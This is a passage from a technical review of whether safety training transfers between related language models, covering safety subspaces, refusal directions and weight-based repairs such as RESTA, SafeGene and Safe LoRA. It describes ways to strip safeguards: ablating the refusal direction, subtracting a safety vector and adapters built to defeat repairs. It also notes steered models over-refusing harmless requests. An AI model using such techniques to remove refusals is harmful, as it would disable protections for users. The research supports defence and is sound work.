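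They then examined ΔW, the weight change from safety training, one matrix at a time. Like a low-rank adapter, ΔW responds to certain directions in a layer's input and changes the layer's output along certain directions. Unsafe inputs aligned strongly with ΔW's main input directions, while safe inputs barely did. Its output directions were nearly perpendicular to those of the original matrix. As a result, the activations for unsafe inputs formed a separate cluster, in which a single direction accounted for 62% of the variance, compared with 12% for safe inputs.

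Successful jailbreaks produced activations much like those of safe inputs, so ΔW barely acted on them. A safety change of this kind works only if the layers before it represent harmful requests in a form it acts on. Transferring all of ΔW to a sibling could therefore bring little benefit if the sibling's later training has altered that representation.

Jain and colleagues checked parts of this account on Llama 2 and Llama 3 and again found separate clusters for safe and unsafe requests. But they had to compare the base model with the chat model because Meta did not release a version with instruction training and no safety training, so ΔW for these models includes everything the chat model learned after pretraining.

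They also ran a direct test of transfer between siblings. Starting from one instruction-tuned copy of the tiny model, they made safe versions by three methods:

- supervised fine-tuning on safe answers;
- direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers;
- unlearning, which also trains the model away from unsafe answers.

They then added the ΔW from one method to a model made by another, in varying amounts. Supervised fine-tuning had produced the weakest safeguards, with one type of jailbreak succeeding 88% of the time, compared with 32% for DPO and 27% for unlearning. Adding the ΔW from a stronger method lowered jailbreak success while preserving accuracy on safe inputs. The three models were also linearly connected.

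The conditions were about as favourable as they could be, because all three changes started from the same weights and taught the same response to unsafe inputs. Jain and colleagues could also improve the supervised model just by adding more of its own ΔW, so a second change may have helped mainly by moving the weights further in a similar direction.

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested the subspace idea on five Llama and Qwen models with roughly one to seven billion weights and reached the opposite conclusion. They used the weight change from base to aligned model and, as a purer alternative, the change from fine-tuning the base on safe answers alone. For each matrix, they used singular value decomposition to split the change into separate directions, ranked by how much each contributes. They took the top-ranked directions as the candidate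 safety subspace.

In the first test, they fine-tuned the safe models on maths problems and, separately, on harmful answers. They measured how much of each update fell inside the candidate subspace. A real safety subspace should contain more of the harmful update than of the maths update. The candidate subspace contained the same share of both, and no more than a random subspace of the same size.

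The top-ranked directions influenced behaviour somewhat more than random ones, but this was true for both maths and harmful training. Keeping only the part of the maths update in these directions gave better maths scores than keeping a random part of equal size, and doing the same with the harmful update gave more harmful answers. The advantage could be small. For the smallest Llama model, keeping three quarters of the directions raised harmfulness from 2.80 to 3.66 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.55 and 3.56 for two random controls.

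They next trained on a mixture of maths and harmful examples and deleted the part of the update that lay inside the supposed safety subspace. Harmfulness fell, but the method did worse than deleting random directions because maths accuracy fell faster.

Finally, Ponkshe and colleagues compared the main directions of the different updates. The maths and harmful updates overlapped most, or the maths and safety updates when they used the models trained only on safe answers. A shared safety subspace should instead make the harmful and alignment updates overlap most, because these change the same behaviour in opposite ways. The researchers conclude that safety is entangled with general learning and that no linear subspace isolates it.

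These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the two groups examined different sides of a weight change. Take the simplest possible case, a change of rank one:

ΔW = b aᵀ

A rank-one weight update reads direction a in the layer's input and writes to direction b in its output. Jain and colleagues' main evidence that safety training is selective concerns a, since only unsafe inputs activate it. Ponkshe and colleagues' weight tests concern b, because their projection restricts what an update can write but not what it reads. A safety update could easily read a signal that only harmful requests produce and write along directions that maths training also uses. It would then look specific in Jain and colleagues' test and general in Ponkshe and colleagues'. Repeating the projection tests on the input side would show whether this happens in full-sized models.

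Ponkshe and colleagues expect methods that filter updates by subspace to reduce usefulness along with harmfulness, but Yang and colleagues reported no loss of usefulness. Timing may explain the difference. Yang and colleagues applied their penalty during training, when the model could still learn the task another way, while Ponkshe and colleagues removed parts of a finished update. Safe LoRA also modifies finished updates, and in Yang and colleagues' comparison its accuracy averaged 81.0%, against 83.3% for ordinary fine-tuning.

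The evidence is against safety being a self-contained module that a developer can move between siblings. A safety vector probably also encodes other things the model learned, and affects some of the same directions as the sibling's own training. Transfer can still work, because it requires only that the two changes interact weakly. Repairs built on safety vectors rely on that weak interaction.

### The refusal direction

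Arditi and colleagues found a refusal direction in each of 13 chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion weights. The direction is the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and on harmless requests. When they removed it from the activations of Llama 3 8B Instruct, the refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 95% to 1%. When they added it, models refused harmless requests too, and a Gemma model declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous. They named the direction for its effect and acknowledge that it might represent something like "harm" or "danger". They also showed that a change to the weights can have exactly the same effect as removing the direction from the activations, so siblings that share a refusal direction may also be vulnerable to the same weight change.

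### Do relatives share it?

Arditi and colleagues checked four base models for the refusal direction found in their chat versions. They ran harmful and harmless instructions through both models in each pair and measured how similar the activations were to that direction. The base and chat models gave nearly the same results, with high similarity on harmful instructions and low similarity on harmless ones. The researchers infer that pretraining creates the direction and safety training then uses it.

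Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, tested whether such directions still work when moved from one model to another. Their main models belong to the Llama 3.1 8B family described earlier: the base, the first-stage checkpoint of Tülu 3 and Meta's Instruct version. They estimated a refusal direction in each, then removed it while the model answered 100 harmful requests and added it for 100 harmless ones. The table gives the share of answers that opened with a refusal phrase.

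| Model being steered | Source of the direction | Harmful requests refused, direction removed | Harmless requests refused, direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | No steering | 21% | 1% |
| Base | Base | 17% | 59% |
| Tülu 3, first stage | No steering | 99% | 1% |
| Tülu 3, first stage | Tülu 3, first stage | 79% | 100% |
| Tülu 3, first stage | Base | 99% | 85% |
| Instruct | No steering | 98% | 0% |
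| Instruct | Instruct | 1% | 100% |
| Instruct | Tülu 3, first stage | 36% | 98% |
| Instruct | Base | 95% | 8% |

The base model's refusal direction has almost no effect on Instruct. Du and colleagues found similarly limited transfer from base to chat model in small Qwen and Gemma pairs. They also estimated a truthfulness direction, which separates true statements from false ones, and this direction did transfer. The base model's version flipped Instruct's true-or-false judgements about as well as Instruct's own. Post-training changed the refusal direction but left the truthfulness direction largely intact.

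Kissane and colleagues (2024), whose result Du and colleagues cite, found that transfer in the opposite direction, from the instruct model to the base, does work. Kissane and colleagues also found that base models refuse some harmful requests without any safety training, which fits the 21% in the table.

The most relevant result for siblings comes from applying Tülu's direction to Instruct. Neither model descends from the other, so this is a true sibling transfer, although Du and colleagues treat the first-stage Tülu checkpoint as an intermediate stage between base and Instruct. Removing Tülu's direction cut Instruct's refusals by 62 percentage points, about 64% of the 97-point cut from removing Instruct's own direction. Adding Tülu's direction worked almost perfectly.

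The same row shows that the retained effect, R, can be misleading. Removing Tülu's direction lowers refusals by 62 points on the sibling but only 20 on Tülu, so R = −62 / −20 = 3.1. Taken literally, this means the direction works three times as well on the sibling as on the model it came from.

Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, followed the refusal direction through the post-training of Ai2's OLMo 2 with one billion weights. Labunets estimated the direction separately in the released base and in a released checkpoint from each later stage: supervised fine-tuning, DPO, a first round of reinforcement learning and the final Instruct model. Removing the direction made almost no difference in the base, which rarely refused. The later checkpoints refused nearly every harmful request in the test, and removing the direction reduced their refusals. The effect was clearly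 smaller after supervised fine-tuning than at later stages, as it was in Tülu's first-stage checkpoint.

The directions from supervised fine-tuning and every later stage pointed nearly the same way as the final one, so preference training and reinforcement learning changed the direction little after supervised fine-tuning, at least in this model. Labunets compared the directions but did not apply one checkpoint's direction to another. The closest evidence that a direction keeps working in a differently trained model is therefore still Du and colleagues' test of Tülu's direction on Instruct.

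### Present or in control?

These results make sense together if a direction can be present in a model without controlling refusal. A direction is present if the activations for harmful and harmless requests differ along it, and it controls refusal if changing it changes whether the model refuses. Arditi and colleagues' test of base models shows only that the direction is present. Pretraining probably teaches a model to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, since that helps it predict text, and post-training then connects this distinction to refusal.

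This would also explain why transfer works better from instruct to base than from base to instruct. A base model rarely refuses, so its average difference between harmful and harmless requests mostly reflects what the requests are about. An instruct model refuses the harmful ones, so its difference also includes the decision to refuse. The instruct model's direction can therefore push a base model towards refusing, whereas the base model's direction may miss most of what controls refusal in the instruct model.

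The table shows separately whether the direction can cause refusals and whether a model needs it to refuse. Adding the base model's direction to Tülu's first-stage checkpoint made it refuse 85% of harmless requests, so the direction was usually enough to cause a refusal. With the same direction removed, the checkpoint still refused 99% of harmful requests, so it didn't need the direction to refuse them. A researcher who tried only one of these interventions would have drawn the wrong conclusion about whether the direction had transferred.

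Du and colleagues found a very low cosine between the base model's refusal direction and the other two, which seems to contradict Arditi and colleagues' finding that the chat model's direction is clearly expressed in base models. This may be partly because Du and colleagues picked the most effective layer and token position for each model. If those layers differed, the directions could have a low cosine even if the models were similar throughout. Labunets avoided this problem by comparing the checkpoints layer by layer.

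### More than one direction, and the wording of refusals

A single direction doesn't always account for all of a model's refusals. Tülu's first-stage checkpoint still refused 79% of harmful requests with its own refusal direction removed. On Llama 2 7B, Arditi and colleagues' weight change gave an attack success rate of 80% with no system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) but only 23% with the model's default one, so some way of refusing evidently remained.

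Labunets measured how concentrated refusal is with a quantity called stable rank. Each harmful request shifts the activations away from the average for harmless requests. With these shifts as the rows of a matrix M, the stable rank is

sr(M) = (sum of the squares of all entries of M) / (largest singular value of M)²

The result is 1 if every shift lies along the same line and 3 if the shifts are spread evenly over three perpendicular directions. For OLMo, it was between about 1 and 3 on sets of 60 prompts. The shifts therefore lie mostly along one direction, but sometimes along others too. Labunets also cites earlier studies that found several independent refusal directions.

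Labunets traces this concentration to the repetitive wording of refusals. Models learn refusals from example answers, many of which begin with the same word, such as the "I" in "I'm sorry". For the first word r of an answer, training pushes the final layer's activations along

w_r − Wp

where w_r is the output vector for that word and Wp is the average of all the output vectors, weighted by the probabilities the model currently gives them. If every refusal starts with the same word, w_r is the same for every example and all the pushes share a large common part. If the examples start with different words, the pushes spread out. Labunets proves that the stable rank of the training targets is 1 divided by the share of the commonest first word. It is 1 if all refusals begin with "I", 2 if half of them do, and 16 if the examples are split equally among sixteen words.

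To test the idea, Labunets trained copies of OLMo's Instruct model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions. Each copy's refusals began with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different words. Labunets compared the copies at the point where each first refused about 60% of the questions. Copies with more varied refusals had a higher stable rank, and removing the refusal direction reduced their refusals by less. The pattern also appeared in the unmodified model, where the attack was weaker on groups of prompts with more varied refusals.

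Varied wording is a promising way to make refusals more robust, but the evidence comes from one small model and 40 training questions. Labunets tested only the removal of a single direction and doubts that varied wording would be a complete defence.

The wording result also makes the comparison between siblings harder to interpret. Tülu's direction may work on Meta's Instruct version because both models inherited the same representation of harm from their base, or because both developers trained on refusals with similar openings. Refusal directions in models from unrelated families are also relevant here, but a cleaner test would be to train two siblings to refuse in deliberately different words and check whether their directions still matched.

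## Can one safety update repair many fine-tuned siblings?

Fine-tuning can weaken a chat model's refusals even when the training data contains nothing harmful. Retraining every fine-tuned model for safety is expensive, and a company that downloads somebody else's model may lack the data. One safety update shared by a family of models would avoid both problems.

### How much safety does fine-tuning cost?

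Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, measured the loss of safety in models that other people had published. They compared eight relatives of Meta's Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with the Instruct model on five tests of harmful requests. The relatives scored 4.9 percentage points lower on average, with individual results ranging from a loss of 17.5 points to a gain of 6.2. The largest loss came from the original base model, which never had the Instruct version's safety training. Without it, the average loss was 3.1 points. Four relatives of Qwen3-1.7B showed no average loss of safety. Their main problem was refusing more harmless requests.

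The loss of safety from fine-tuning is just as uneven in other studies. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), fine-tuning on school maths problems made a Gemma and a Llama model substantially less safe, though harmful training did more damage. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) paired 14 medical models with general-purpose counterparts. The medical model gave fewer unsafe responses in only seven pairs, and the overall difference was not significant. In *CSULoRA*, Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026) found the harm from harmless data so inconsistent that they mixed unsafe examples into their fine-tuning data to get a reliable effect. A shared repair therefore has to work on siblings that have lost very different amounts of safety, including some that have lost none.

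### Adding a safety vector

Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, proposed a simple repair called RESTA (Restoring Safety through Task Arithmetic). They add a safety vector to the fine-tuned model:

θ_repaired = θ_tuned + γδ, where δ = θ_aligned − θ_weakened

Here θ_aligned is the original chat model, θ_weakened is a copy that they deliberately trained to answer harmful questions, and γ sets the strength of the repair. Unlike the pretrained base model, the weakened copy is still helpful, so the difference should consist mostly of safety. (Subtracting δ from a chat model would weaken it, so a published safety vector can also serve as an attack.)

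The reasoning behind RESTA is that fine-tuning adds a useful task change T but also moves the model some distance λ against the safety vector:

θ_tuned = θ_aligned + T − λδ

Adding γδ to damage of −λδ leaves −(λ − γ)δ, so the damage cancels exactly when γ equals λ. In practice nobody knows λ, and training on maths may also damage safety in directions other than δ. Bhardwaj and colleagues used γ = 0.5 throughout.

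RESTA transfers a safety update between siblings. The vector δ turns the weakened copy back into the aligned model, and RESTA applies it to a different descendant of that model.

Bhardwaj and colleagues tested RESTA on Llama 2 7B Chat. They fine-tuned it separately on general instructions in Chinese, Hindi and English, on code and on maths, once with LoRA and once by updating all the weights. They used one safety vector for all five LoRA models and another for the five fully fine-tuned ones. GPT-4 judged the answers to CatQA, a set of 550 harmful questions they had written. The original chat model gave harmful answers to 2.2% of them. LoRA fine-tuning raised the average to 33.6%, and RESTA lowered it to 13.2%. For full fine-tuning, the average was 22.2% before RESTA and 4.7% after.

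The weakened copy had been trained on some of the CatQA questions, so three existing test sets are a fairer check. On those, RESTA cut harmful answers from 18.6% to 6.2% for LoRA and from 9.2% to 1.6% for full fine-tuning. Some models remained far from safe, and the LoRA model for code still answered 21% of CatQA questions harmfully. The repair was also weaker on Chinese questions, where it lowered harmful answers from 55% to 38% for the Chinese and English LoRA models, compared with 15% for the original chat model.

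The safety update slightly reduced performance on the intended tasks. LoRA models lost an average of 2.4% of their task score, and fully fine-tuned models lost 0.5%. The largest drop was 1.2 points on a programming test, or two of the 164 problems.

Bhardwaj and colleagues also combined RESTA with DARE (Drop and Rescale), an existing method for merging models. DARE sets a random share p of the entries in the fine-tuning update to zero and divides the rest by 1 − p, which keeps the expected value of each entry the same. With p = 0.3, it multiplies the remaining entries by about 1.43. This is intended to leave fewer entries that counteract the safety vector. On the three existing test sets, adding DARE improved the result for LoRA from 6.2% to 5.1% but slightly worsened it for full fine-tuning, from 1.6% to 1.8%. DARE on its own had little effect, so most of the improvement comes from the safety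 vector.

RESTA reduced task performance much more in later tests. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues applied it at the same strength to two newer models after fine-tuning them to follow detailed instructions. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, attack success fell from 60.6% to 5.2%, but the instruction-following score fell from 83.0% to 66.5%. The model had scored 73.6% before any fine-tuning, so the repair removed more than the training had added. Gemma-3-4B showed the same pattern. The unsafe examples in these models' training data had done more damage than the harmless training in the original tests, but that doesn't explain why the safety vector was so much more disruptive at the same strength.

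### Keeping only part of the vector

One possible explanation is that a safety vector contains changes that have nothing to do with safety and interfere with other abilities. Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *LSSF*, try to filter those out. Their method, Low-Rank Safety Subspace Fusion, adds a projected version of the vector:

θ_repaired = θ_tuned + αPδ

For each weight matrix, they run harmful requests paired with safe refusals through the aligned model and record the matrix's outputs. Singular value decomposition then finds the directions along which these outputs vary most. The projection P keeps the part of δ whose output lies along the top directions and discards the rest. LSSF also gives extra weight to the strongest of these directions.

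The number of directions LSSF keeps differs from matrix to matrix. If direction i accounts for a share pᵢ of the total squared size of the outputs, it contributes −pᵢ log pᵢ to the entropy. LSSF keeps directions, starting with the largest, until their contributions reach a chosen fraction of the total entropy. For example, if three directions had shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 (invented figures), they would contribute about 0.25, 0.32 and 0.23. The first two make up 71% of the total entropy, so a threshold of 70% would keep two directions.

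The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Task scores measure accuracy for the first two tasks and overlap with reference answers for the third. Safety is the refusal rate on AdvBench.

| Fine-tuning task | Score, no repair | Score, RESTA | Score, LSSF | Refusals, no repair | Refusals, RESTA | Refusals, LSSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 4% | 51% | 100% |
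| Question topics | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.64 | 4% | 33% | 100% |
| Medical answers | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.42 | 11% | 91% | 99% |

This comparison probably exaggerates the advantage of filtering, because it added RESTA's vector at full strength, twice the strength Bhardwaj and colleagues used. On Qwen2.5-7B, the same version of RESTA worked nearly as well as LSSF on news topics, with no loss of accuracy. The fine-tuning data also included harmful examples, which is why the unrepaired models refused so little. The results are therefore weaker evidence about ordinary fine-tuning.

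A second experiment isolates the effect of the filter better. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to resist jailbreaks. The fine-tuned model refused 98% of AdvBench requests, up from 87%, but its score on a set of hard reasoning tasks fell from 68.3 to 20.0. When they added only the part of that change that passed the filter to the original model, it also refused 98%, and its reasoning score was 68.5. The filter had evidently removed something damaging, but Ponkshe and colleagues' results make it unlikely that the remaining directions affect only safety.

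### One adapter for a family

RESTA and LSSF apply a fixed change. Wang, Kou and colleagues (2026), in *SafeGene*, let the strength of the change vary between layers and adjust it for each target. The method has three steps:

1. **Distil an adapter.** Wang and colleagues make a weakened copy of an aligned model and attach a LoRA adapter to every layer. They train the adapter so that the copy gives safe answers to harmful requests and assigns similar probabilities to words as the aligned model does. A further term in the training objective preserves its answers to harmless requests.
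2. **Select layers.** They measure the average size of each layer's activations on harmful and on harmless text, and score the layer by max(0, μ_harmful − kμ_harmless), where k sets the penalty for responding to harmless text. They keep the adapter in the top 70% of layers.
3. **Refit the strengths.** In each target model, they multiply the adapter's change in layer ℓ by a single number α_ℓ, which starts at 1. They tune these numbers on 64 harmful requests and 64 examples of the target's own task. One penalty holds the numbers close to 1, and a weaker one pushes unneeded ones towards 0.

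The first two steps happen once per family and use none of the target models. The third step refits only about twenty numbers, since Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers, whereas the adapter has 458,752 parameters for a single 3,584 by 3,584 matrix.

Wang and colleagues tested five instruction-tuned models on four tasks: sorting news by topic, judging the sentiment of film reviews, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and answering yes-or-no questions about a passage. They made one adapter for each model and reused it on that model's four fine-tunes. They measured safety with three sets of harmful requests (BeaverTails, AdvBench and DirectRefusal). The table gives attack success averaged over the tasks and safety tests.

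| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | After SafeGene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.7% | 42.9% | 32.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.0% | 51.0% | 29.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28.6% | 41.9% | 32.6% |
| GLM-4-9B | 23.1% | 23.7% | 11.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 36.7% | 40.2% | 35.8% |
| Average | 32.2% | 39.9% | 28.4% |

Fine-tuning raised average attack success by 7.70 points, and SafeGene then lowered it by 11.48. Average task accuracy barely moved, from 90.06% to 90.12%.

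SafeGene's gains differ greatly between models. It lowered attack success by 21.5 points in Qwen2.5-1.5B but by only 4.4 in Llama-3-8B. Fine-tuning had raised Llama's attack success by just 3.5 points, however, so SafeGene more than reversed the increase. In Qwen3-1.7B, it lowered attack success by 9.3 points, about 70% of the increase from fine-tuning. GLM-4-9B had lost almost no safety, yet its attack success halved. SafeGene therefore adds protection even when fine-tuning has done little damage. A small gain could mean that a family's adapter was weak to begin with or that it transferred poorly. Comparing the adapter's effect on the weakened copy with its effect on the targets would show which.

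The absolute rates also depend heavily on the judge. The main judge, Beaver-dam-7B, is a model trained to spot harmful answers, and it flagged 43% of the answers from the fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B. A second judge, Qwen3.5-Flash, flagged 80 of a sample of 2,400, or about 3%. SafeGene reduced successful attacks under both judges. Under Qwen3.5-Flash, they rose from 56 to 80 with fine-tuning and fell to 11 with the repair.

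### How much is transfer and how much is refitting?

SafeGene's third step trains on the target, so some of its benefit could come from that training. Wang and colleagues checked this by leaving all the scalars at 1, which attaches the selected layers of the adapter unchanged. Averaged over the four versions of Qwen2.5-7B, attack success on BeaverTails was:

- 49.6% with no repair;
- 36.0% with the adapter unchanged;
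- 34.6% after refitting.

Transferring the adapter unchanged therefore gave 13.6 of the 15.0 points, or about 91% of the improvement. Refitting added the other 1.4 points and raised average accuracy from 90.4% to 91.0%. Refitting may matter more in Llama-3-8B, where the adapter had less effect, but this test covered only one Qwen model.

One reason to be careful about extending the result to chat models is that the targets were trained on narrow tasks. Learning to label news articles probably interferes with a safety change less than new chat training would. RESTA's targets were a harder test in this respect, because some of them learned to follow general instructions in another language.

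The other concern is over-refusal. The accuracy tests contain few requests that sound alarming, so a model could refuse many harmless questions about medicines or weapons and still score well. Wang and colleagues say over-refusal still needs checking. A random adapter of equal size would also have been a useful control.

### Trimming the harmful part of an update

A developer can repair a fine-tuned model by adding safety back or by removing the part of the fine-tuning that seems to have damaged it. *TRACE* (2026) divides repairs this way, with RESTA in the first group and methods such as Safe LoRA in the second.

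According to *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), Safe LoRA compares the fine-tuning update in each layer with the difference between an aligned model and its base. Where the two point in very different directions, it projects the update onto the subspace of the alignment difference and discards the rest. SafeMERGE also looks for layers that have moved away from safe behaviour, but it blends them with the matching layers of a safe model.

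Safe LoRA gives siblings a common reference rather than a common repair. It adds nothing to the model, so the best it can normally do is undo the damage from fine-tuning, whereas SafeGene can make a fine-tuned model safer than its parent. This may partly explain why SafeGene did better when Wang and colleagues compared them on Qwen2.5-7B. Average attack success on two tests was 47.5% with no repair, 40.6% with Safe LoRA, 37.8% with SafeMERGE and 33.8% with SafeGene. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, Safe LoRA lowered the rate only from 54.8% to 52.2%.

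Its performance varies a great deal between models. When Marchenko Breneur and colleagues ran Safe LoRA with its default settings, attack success in Gemma-3-4B fell from 48.9% to 4.0%, with no loss of instruction-following. In Llama-3.2-3B it rose slightly, from 60.6% to 62.1%. Their own method, CSULoRA, shrinks the suspicious parts of an update instead of deleting them. It keeps whatever lies within the main input and output directions of the alignment difference, and multiplies each remaining part by

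1 / (1 + E/E_ref)

where E is the squared size of that part and E_ref is based mainly on the size of the part it keeps. A part as large as the reference shrinks by half, while a small one stays almost intact. Attack success fell below 2% in both models, and most of the gain in instruction-following survived.

### A different repair for each adapter

These methods all use the same safety vector, adapter or reference for every fine-tune of a model. Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues (2026), in *You Snooze, You Lose*, argue that no single correction can work for every sibling. Their method, neural weight translation, calculates a new correction for each adapter from that adapter's weights.

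One study fine-tuned LoRA adapters in eight fields, including medicine, law and chemistry, and trained a safe counterpart of each on the same material plus safety data. It then trained a neural network, called the translator, to change an unsafe adapter's weights so that they approximate those of its safe counterpart. A user can apply the trained translator to a new adapter without any training data.

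The full system combines two translators. One makes small corrections that preserve the adapter's expertise, while the other makes large corrections that lower attack success but often push different adapters towards the same generic result. A third network looks at simple statistics of each weight matrix and sets a number g between 0 and 1:

W_repaired = (1 − g)W_cautious + gW_aggressive

Across seven base models with 7 to 72 billion weights, the system cut average attack success from about 70% to 13%. The repaired adapters' answers to expert questions were on average 88% similar to the original adapters' answers, and their accuracy fell by 3.7 points. When Arazzi and colleagues left a whole field out of the translator's training, one measure of attack success in that field was only 0.7 to 6.7 points higher.

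The adapters were attached to pretrained base models, which had little refusal behaviour to lose. The translator therefore gives an adapter the safety it could have had with better training, rather than restoring the safety of an aligned parent.

They base their case against a single correction on a comparison of weight changes. For each field, they subtracted the unsafe adapter's update from the safe adapter's. In Qwen2.5-7B, the cosine of these differences between fields averaged 0.028, so the change that made a medical adapter safe was almost at right angles to the one that made a legal adapter safe.

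This does not rule out one correction working for both. Suppose a model's safety rises with its first weight and doesn't depend on two others. The changes (0.2, 1, 0) and (0.2, 0, 1) have a cosine of only 0.04, but each would raise safety by the same amount in either model. The remaining entries could reflect chance differences between training runs. The measured cosine of 0.028 is also far above the roughly 0.0002 expected by chance for a matrix of 3,584 by 3,584 weights, so the fields do share a small component. SafeGene's unchanged adapter worked on four different tasks, which suggests that a small shared component can be enough. The direct test is to add the medical correction to the legal adapter and measure its refusals.

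Arazzi and colleagues also compared their method with several trimming methods. CSULoRA, which had done very well in its developers' tests, lowered attack success only from 54.1% to 43.6%. Such disagreements are common in this field. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *SafeTune* that researchers typically test a repair on models they fine-tuned themselves, with their own judge and their own versions of competing methods. *SafeTune* is a software library meant to run the same tests on more than thirty methods.

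### What each method needs to know about its target

*HyperSafe* (2026) also tailors its repair to the target, but uses the target's activations instead of its weights. From these, a generator trained on other fine-tunes of the same model produces a small add-on network. On fine-tuned models that it had not trained on, harmful responses fell from between 19% and 31% to below 1%. Its requirements are quite different from those of a fixed safety vector:

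| Method | Preparation for the family | What it needs from each target |
|---|---|---|
| RESTA | A safety vector | The weights, and with DARE also the weights that fine-tuning started from |
| LSSF | A safety vector, filtered using harmful requests | The weights |
| SafeGene | A safety adapter | The weights, 64 harmful requests and 64 examples of its task |
| Safe LoRA | An aligned model and its base | The fine-tuning update |
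| SafeMERGE | An aligned model, a reference without its safety, and a safe adapter | The fine-tuning update |
| Neural weight translation | A translator trained on many pairs of adapters | The adapter, with matrices of the right shape |
| HyperSafe | A generator trained on fine-tunes of the same model | Activations on a set of test inputs |

None of the methods in the table needs the target's original training data, unlike methods that intervene during fine-tuning. Seth and colleagues note that only someone who still controls the training run can use the latter. But all the methods in the table require the user to know which model the target was fine-tuned from, and public repositories don't always record that.

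Neural weight translation takes the least work for a person who has just downloaded an adapter, but it requires the most preparation, because somebody has to train dozens of adapters in safe and unsafe versions for each base model. Its developers trained the translator on rank-32 adapters, so an adapter of another rank passes through unchanged unless the user first converts it. The method also relies on the adapter's publisher not trying to defeat it. When Arazzi and colleagues made an adapter designed to defeat the translator, the repaired model answered 85% of harmful questions, compared with 2.5% for an ordinary version of the same adapter.

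### Models made by other people

In most of these tests, the researchers made the fine-tunes themselves, often with one recipe and a few datasets. Models on a public site differ in training method, purpose and quality, so they are a better test of whether one update can work for a whole family.

Han and Takahashi tried this on the Llama and Qwen relatives described at the start of this section. They computed a direction much like the refusal direction from the Instruct model's activations and turned it into a rank-one adapter. They attached the same adapter to every relative without further training. In the Llama family, the average safety score rose by 8.5 points, more than the 4.9 points the relatives had lost, with little change in over-refusal or general knowledge. In the Qwen family, safety also rose above that of the Instruct model, but the trade-off with over-refusal and general knowledge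 was sharper. The result depended on which of six methods they used to compute the direction.

Arazzi and colleagues downloaded 14 adapters from Hugging Face, including five designed to remove refusals. The models gave harmful and coherent answers to 49.2% of 1,000 prompts before translation and 34.9% after, a much smaller improvement than in the main experiments. Twelve adapters became safer and two became slightly less safe. Among individual answers, 207 went from harmful to safe and 61 went from safe to harmful.

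## Can a safety adapter trained on one checkpoint be attached to a later or different one?

Most of the repairs described so far were applied to lightly fine-tuned models, often trained for a single task. A base model can change far more when its developer continues pretraining on billions of words of new text, releases a new version, or turns it into a chat model through extensive post-training. If an old safety adapter still worked after such changes, a developer could train it once and reuse it across releases. The first-order argument gives some reason to doubt that it would, because its limit on how much an adapter can lose gets looser as the two models become more different.

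### Moving chat training into another language

A developer who wants a Chinese chatbot often starts from a mainly English base model and continues its pretraining on Chinese text. The result still has to learn to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, which normally requires new examples and human ratings in Chinese. Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Chat Vector*, tried copying this training from an English chat model instead. They computed the task vector τ = θ_chat − θ_base and added it to the base that had learned Chinese:

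θ_new = θ_continued + τ

In their main experiment, θ_continued was the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 after further pretraining on 3.1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese. The chat vector τ came from Meta's Llama 2 Chat. It includes every change Meta made to the model after pretraining, so it is much broader than a safety vector.

Huang and colleagues measured safety with 200 Chinese prompts in each of seven categories, such as insults, crime and privacy, and used GPT-3.5 as the judge. The table shows the average of the seven rates of unsafe answers.

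| How the Chinese model was made | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|
| Base, Chinese pretraining, Chinese fine-tuning | 21.4% |
| Llama 2 Chat, Chinese pretraining, Chinese fine-tuning | 7.9% |
| Base, Chinese pretraining, chat vector | 6.1% |
| Base, Chinese pretraining, Chinese fine-tuning, chat vector | 3.4% |

Adding the chat vector after the Chinese training made the model safer than training Llama 2 Chat on Chinese did. This is probably because the Chinese training weakened Llama 2 Chat's safety, whereas a vector added afterwards isn't changed by that training. The biggest improvement was on insults, where adding the vector to the fine-tuned model cut unsafe answers from 66% to 7.5%.

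Adding the chat vector could also switch a model's answers from Chinese to English. Huang and colleagues repeated the test on Chinese-LLaMA, which other developers had trained on Chinese. With the vector at full strength and no Chinese fine-tuning, only 21% of the model's answers to the safety prompts were in Chinese, and most of the rest were in English. Halving the vector raised the share of Chinese answers to 99.9%, but it also raised the share of unsafe answers from 0.7% to 16.2%. This trade-off disappeared when the model had already received Chinese fine-tuning. With half the vector, the fine-tuned model answered entirely in Chinese and gave unsafe answers to 0.4% of prompts, compared with 1.7% without the vector.

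Longer training can also change a model's shape. Breeze-7B, a Chinese descendant of the Mistral base model, has a different vocabulary size, so the matrices that convert between tokens and activations don't match Mistral's. Huang and colleagues left those matrices out and added the rest of Mistral's chat vector at half strength. The combined model scored 7.77 out of 10 for answer quality, against 7.34 for the chat version that Breeze's developers trained. Huang and colleagues did not report a safety score for the combined model.

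These tests used ordinary harmful prompts rather than jailbreaks. Huang and colleagues also had no access to Meta's training data, so they could not compare their method with equivalent post-training in Chinese. But they showed that a large part of a chat model's safety can carry over to a base model that has since been trained on another language. *ParamΔ for Direct Weight Mixing* (2025) proposes much the same arithmetic as a general substitute for post-training.

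### Erasing concepts from other people's image models

At about the same time, another group tried to make safety adapters for image models that would work on every descendant. Text-to-image diffusion models start from random noise and remove it step by step, guided by a written prompt. Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *One-dimensional Adapter to Rule Them All*, trained adapters that stop such a model from drawing one particular concept, for example Snoopy, nudity or the style of Van Gogh. In each layer that the adapter changes, the calculation becomes

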